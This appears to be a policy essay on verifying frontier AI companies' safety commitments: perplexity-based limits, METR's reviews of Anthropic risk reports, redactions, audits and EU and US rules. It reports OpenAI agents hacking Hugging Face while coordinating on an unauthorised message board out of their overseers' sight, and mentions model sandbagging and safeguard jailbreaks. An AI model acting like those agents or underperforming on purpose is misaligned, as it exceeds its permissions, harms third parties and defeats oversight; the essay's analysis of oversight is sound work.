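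exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on a collection of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

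The proposal is another kind of if-then commitment, in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Measuring loss avoids some problems with dangerous-capability evaluations because it does not depend on recruiting novices or finding the best prompt. But like effective compute, the measure behind Anthropic's first safety buffer, loss does not show what a person could do with the model.

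Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to relying on it as a limit because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve problems and write code. He also argued that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

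The size of that gap is uncertain, but Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates it for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led companies to focus on kinds of training that perplexity does not measure.

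## Whether outsiders can check the tests and the precautions

The company that trains a model usually decides whether the model has reached a threshold. An outsider checking that decision would have to repeat or extend the capability tests, judge whether the company's conclusion follows from the results, and confirm that the promised precautions exist and work. A customer can run a few of the tests on the released model. Judging the conclusion requires internal records and conversations with staff, and confirming the precautions may require access to the company's security systems.

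### What the published documents reveal

The reports that companies published with their models in 2025 mostly failed to support their safety conclusions, because they gave scores without explaining what the scores meant. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the report's four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why o3 was still below the threshold or what score would have put it over. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, and published six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison. Both companies' conclusions may have been right, but readers couldn't check them.

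*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the promises in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which are taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted by importance. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. The standard is deliberately aspirational, so low scores are partly to be expected, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

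The frameworks were especially weak on outside checking. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None scored above 10 percent on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such a standard, an auditor who examines the safeguards can't say whether they pass.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well and then break its commitments. A missing document is the easiest breach to spot. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Its draft framework had also contained specific thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they promised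 at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

### Repeating the tests

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so an outsider who sees it fail a biology test can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is refusing to help. To find out, testers need a version without the refusals, enough computing time and, if they want to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model's unedited reasoning. Even then, they can't repeat the company's own tests without its private questions, and they learn nothing about models the company uses only internally.

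Outside testers sometimes get much higher scores from a model than its developer does. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, and outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from elicitation.

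Companies have since given METR more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. That pilot concerned the risk of AI agents acting against the companies' wishes, so it did not check the biology thresholds.

### Judging the company's reasoning

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents as a result.

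Outside reviewers can find flaws in a developer's evidence, as METR (2026) did in a May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

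In its August report on the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

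METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the decision was.

METR had unusually good access for its related assessment of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

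Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but other researchers can't check how it reached them. For example, METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but by only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement about such questions.

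In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

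Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own view. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and spot investigators who were too friendly to a company. She also thinks it is too early to discuss verification for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She argues that investigators should first produce better evidence.

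Anthropic has also tried using a model as a reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk assessment misrepresented what the company knew. The model rated the draft largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an especially informative incident in full. Anthropic published these criticisms, which are useful, but they came from a model made by the company under review.

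The reports still have some value despite the redactions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. He added that the reports were valuable only if Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

### Investigating after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An outsider could not have learned of it by reading OpenAI's framework.

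OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But OpenAI limited the period they could examine, which was July 7 to 13 according to Fortune and June 26 to July 13 according to Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026).

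The investigators could describe what the agents did, but finding out why would take much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

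### Confirming the precautions

A precaution can be easier to confirm than a threshold because it is something the company has built and can show to a visitor, while the threshold for biological weapons concerns what unknown people could achieve with a model. If a tester finds even one jailbreak that reliably extracts forbidden advice, the safeguard does not meet Karnofsky's standard, however well the company has documented it. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment primer cited AISI's safeguard testers, who had easily jailbroken the models of the time.

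An auditor can easily check whether a filter is running. If it runs on all of 3,000 requests drawn at random, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one request in a thousand bypasses it. A trial of novices to determine whether a model has reached a biological threshold would take more work.

But the auditor has to sample from all the ways people use the model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. An auditor who sampled only customers' requests would have missed all of those chats. To find such a gap, the auditor needs internal records that list everyone with access, and some way to confirm that the list is complete.

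Showing that a filter works well enough is harder than showing that it is turned on. If a red team fails to break it, a better attempt might still succeed, just as a model that fails a capability test might pass a better-designed one. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, described any outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

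The security of model weights is harder still to confirm. An auditor can inspect encryption, access lists and staff procedures but may still miss a weakness. A company may not know that someone has copied its weights, so the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of security. The auditor would also have to judge defences against the most capable states without knowing those states' methods. RAND's highest security standard is designed for such attackers, and Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that it is "currently not possible". Publishing a detailed audit could help thieves, and each auditor with deep access is another potential security risk.

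Partial checks are possible. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon the highest score, though only 50 percent, for evidence that its security measures were sufficient. They did so because Amazon used formal methods, which prove mathematically that part of a system meets its specification. Such a proof does not cover risks outside that part, such as an employee taking a bribe.

### Who has to let the auditors in

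In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that if-then commitments would probably need qualified outside auditors and regulation to succeed. In an example timeline in the Carnegie Endowment primer, he suggested that formal standards and third-party audits could get more emphasis "starting in one to two years". His timing was about right for audits. METR's pilot review of Anthropic's risk report came in October 2025, and in September 2026 companies promised the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Formal standards have moved more slowly, and most outside work so far has been by invitation.

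Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, by experts without major conflicts of interest who see the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic's models did not yet meet the conditions for mandatory review, but the company ran pilots anyway. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic can change its policy.

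California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it doesn't require them to let anyone inspect whether they have. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" also gives the state little to enforce.

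In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) describe the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. They say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The European Union gives regulators more power to inspect. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company under this law can't choose its examiner or veto the findings. But the Commission still has to interpret the test results, which can be ambiguous even when it has legal access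 to the model.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. The companies' minimum standards for their safety controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before they have definite standards to audit against.

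Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire and pay them. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to see internal evidence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its equity. Publishing the evidence would help readers spot a lenient auditor, but companies have good reason to withhold some of it because it could help attackers and competitors.

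Waiting for mature standards has a drawback, because models keep improving in the meantime. Ziosi and co-authors see SB 53 partly as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. That is a reasonable case for starting audits now, provided nobody treats an early audit as proof of safety.

The shortage of qualified people may take longer to fix. METR did much of the outside work described here, often with only a few staff, and companies hire from the same small pool. *Trust but Verify* was co-written by someone who now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.
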